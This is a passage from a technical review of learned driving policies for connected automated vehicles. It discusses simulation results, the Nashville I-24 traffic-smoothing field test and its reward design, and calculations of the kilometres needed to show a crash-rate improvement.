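The fixed-path planner's success rate at the roundabout fell as the penetration rate rose, so adding cooperative vehicles does not automatically improve traffic. CoopDistill's delays fell as penetration rose in all three scenes. At the intersection, it succeeded in every case with only CAVs, so its pooled success rate of 89.0% implies an average of about 85% across the three penetration levels that included human drivers.

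CoopDistill had no collisions involving a CAV in 480 cases per scene, which rules out only collision rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. The larger limitation is that the look-ahead check predicts HDVs with the same response model that moves them in the simulator, so its predictions match how each simulated human will react. On a road, the predictions would be uncertain, and a driver who fails to yield as predicted could invalidate the comparison.

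### One hundred cars near Nashville

The largest road test of learned driving policies in ordinary traffic took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The CIRCLES project, a group of American universities and partners, put 100 partly automated cars into rush-hour traffic to reduce stop-and-go waves. These waves start when one driver brakes slightly and each driver behind brakes a little harder, and they waste fuel because cars keep slowing down and speeding up.

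An earlier experiment showed that a single automated car can calm a traffic wave. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes 22 cars on a circular track, one of them automated. The automated car followed a fixed formula. Jang and colleagues report that the variation in speed fell by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%.

For the highway, the team trained policies in a single-lane simulator. The learned car followed a lead vehicle that repeated speeds recorded on Interstate 24, and 24 IDM vehicles followed the learned car. The team chose IDM settings that let traffic waves grow. They later added a lane-changing model calibrated on data, and *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this addition as a correction to the single-lane simulation.

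The reward was designed mainly to save fuel. It also penalised fuel used by the human drivers behind, so that the car would not save fuel by making them use more. This makes the reward cooperative in the sense used earlier, even though the cars did not communicate. Saving fuel would be a poor objective on its own, because a stationary car uses very little, so the team also rewarded smooth driving and kept the gap ahead between a minimum and a maximum.

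The learned controller left steering to the human driver. One type of controller chose accelerations, and the other only adjusted the settings of the car's adaptive cruise control while the factory system kept the distance. A central server suggested target speeds based on average traffic speeds over stretches of 500 to 800 m, with a delay of about three minutes. The final controller combined a policy for low speeds with one for high speeds.

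The simulations behind that choice assumed a penetration rate of 4%. The table compares the deployed combination with traffic without it. The ranges cover two versions of the speed planner.

| Simulated situation | Fuel per mile | Vehicles per hour | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | −17% to −23% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Free-flowing traffic | 0% | +1.5% | 0% |

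In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed policy would have saved 25% of the fuel by driving 28% slower. Switching to the high-speed policy gave up that fuel saving to avoid holding up the traffic behind. The team settled this trade-off between reward terms by choosing between policies after training.

On the road, 276 cameras on poles recorded the vehicles along a 4.2-mile stretch. The team applied a fuel model to the recorded movements and estimated energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. This estimate depends on the model and on which other vehicles serve as the comparison. In the same experiment, one Toyota RAV4 used a formula instead of a learned policy. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that the variation in speed up to 600 m behind it fell by about half. Reinforcement learning is therefore not required to calm a traffic wave, and the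 published figures do not show that the learned controllers did it better.

The Nashville test is strong evidence that a policy trained among IDM drivers can work in real traffic when its task is narrow. It is much weaker evidence about collision, TTC or jerk rewards, because the cars did not merge or negotiate, and the human drivers and the cruise control provided protection that a fully automated CAV would lack.

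### Trials in 2025 and 2026

More recent trials each cover part of what a learned cooperative policy would need. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes several learned agents that set speed limits on Interstate 24 but do not drive. Fang and colleagues cite 2026 field tests of cooperation in mixed traffic that used an adaptive game-theoretic planner without learning. Yu and colleagues' campus trial and Selim and colleagues' truck test each used one real vehicle.

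The car itself also behaves differently on a road than in a simulator. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) trains a car to smooth traffic waves and considers differences in mass, air drag, engine response and tyre grip. Varying these properties does not prepare a policy for a human driver who stops paying attention.

### How many kilometres would prove it?

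Suppose human drivers crash once every $L$ kilometres on average. A policy with the same crash rate has a probability of $e^{-n/L}$ of driving $n$ kilometres without a crash. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, this probability must fall to 5%:

$$e^{-n/L} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n = L \ln 20 \approx 3L$$

A policy as safe as human drivers would average three crashes over the distance and have only a 5% chance of passing even this test.

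Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Let $m = n/L$ be the number of crashes that human drivers would have over the test distance. A policy that is 20% safer expects $0.8m$, and the difference has to stand out from chance. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, the requirement is approximately

$$0.2\,m \ge 1.64\sqrt{m} + 0.84\sqrt{0.8\,m} \quad \Rightarrow \quad m \approx 144$$

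The table shows both calculations for the two crash rates that Cornelisse and colleagues cite and for American road deaths, which occur about once per 130 million km.

| Human benchmark | Kilometres per event | Distance with no events | Distance to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in San Francisco | 24,800 | 74,000 km | 3.6 million km |
| Police-reported crashes, United States | 800,000 | 2.4 million km | 115 million km |
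| Road deaths, United States | about 130 million | 390 million km | 19 billion km |

The last row is consistent with an estimate by Kalra and Paddock, cited in *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019), that proving safety would take billions of kilometres of driving. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 500 km a day, would cover 2.4 million km in 48 days. The same fleet would need more than six years to show a 20% improvement in police-reported crashes.

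The distance also has to be driven under the right conditions. Retraining the policy with a new reward can change its crash rate, so earlier kilometres may no longer count. A result at a penetration rate of 4% does not carry over to 40%, where CAVs meet each other far more often and human drivers have had time to adapt to them. A simulator can cover the distance in days. At 40 km/h, the 57 years of driving that Sisask and colleagues simulated would be about 20 million km, but a crash rate measured with simulated drivers who always brake in time does not apply to real drivers, who sometimes don't.
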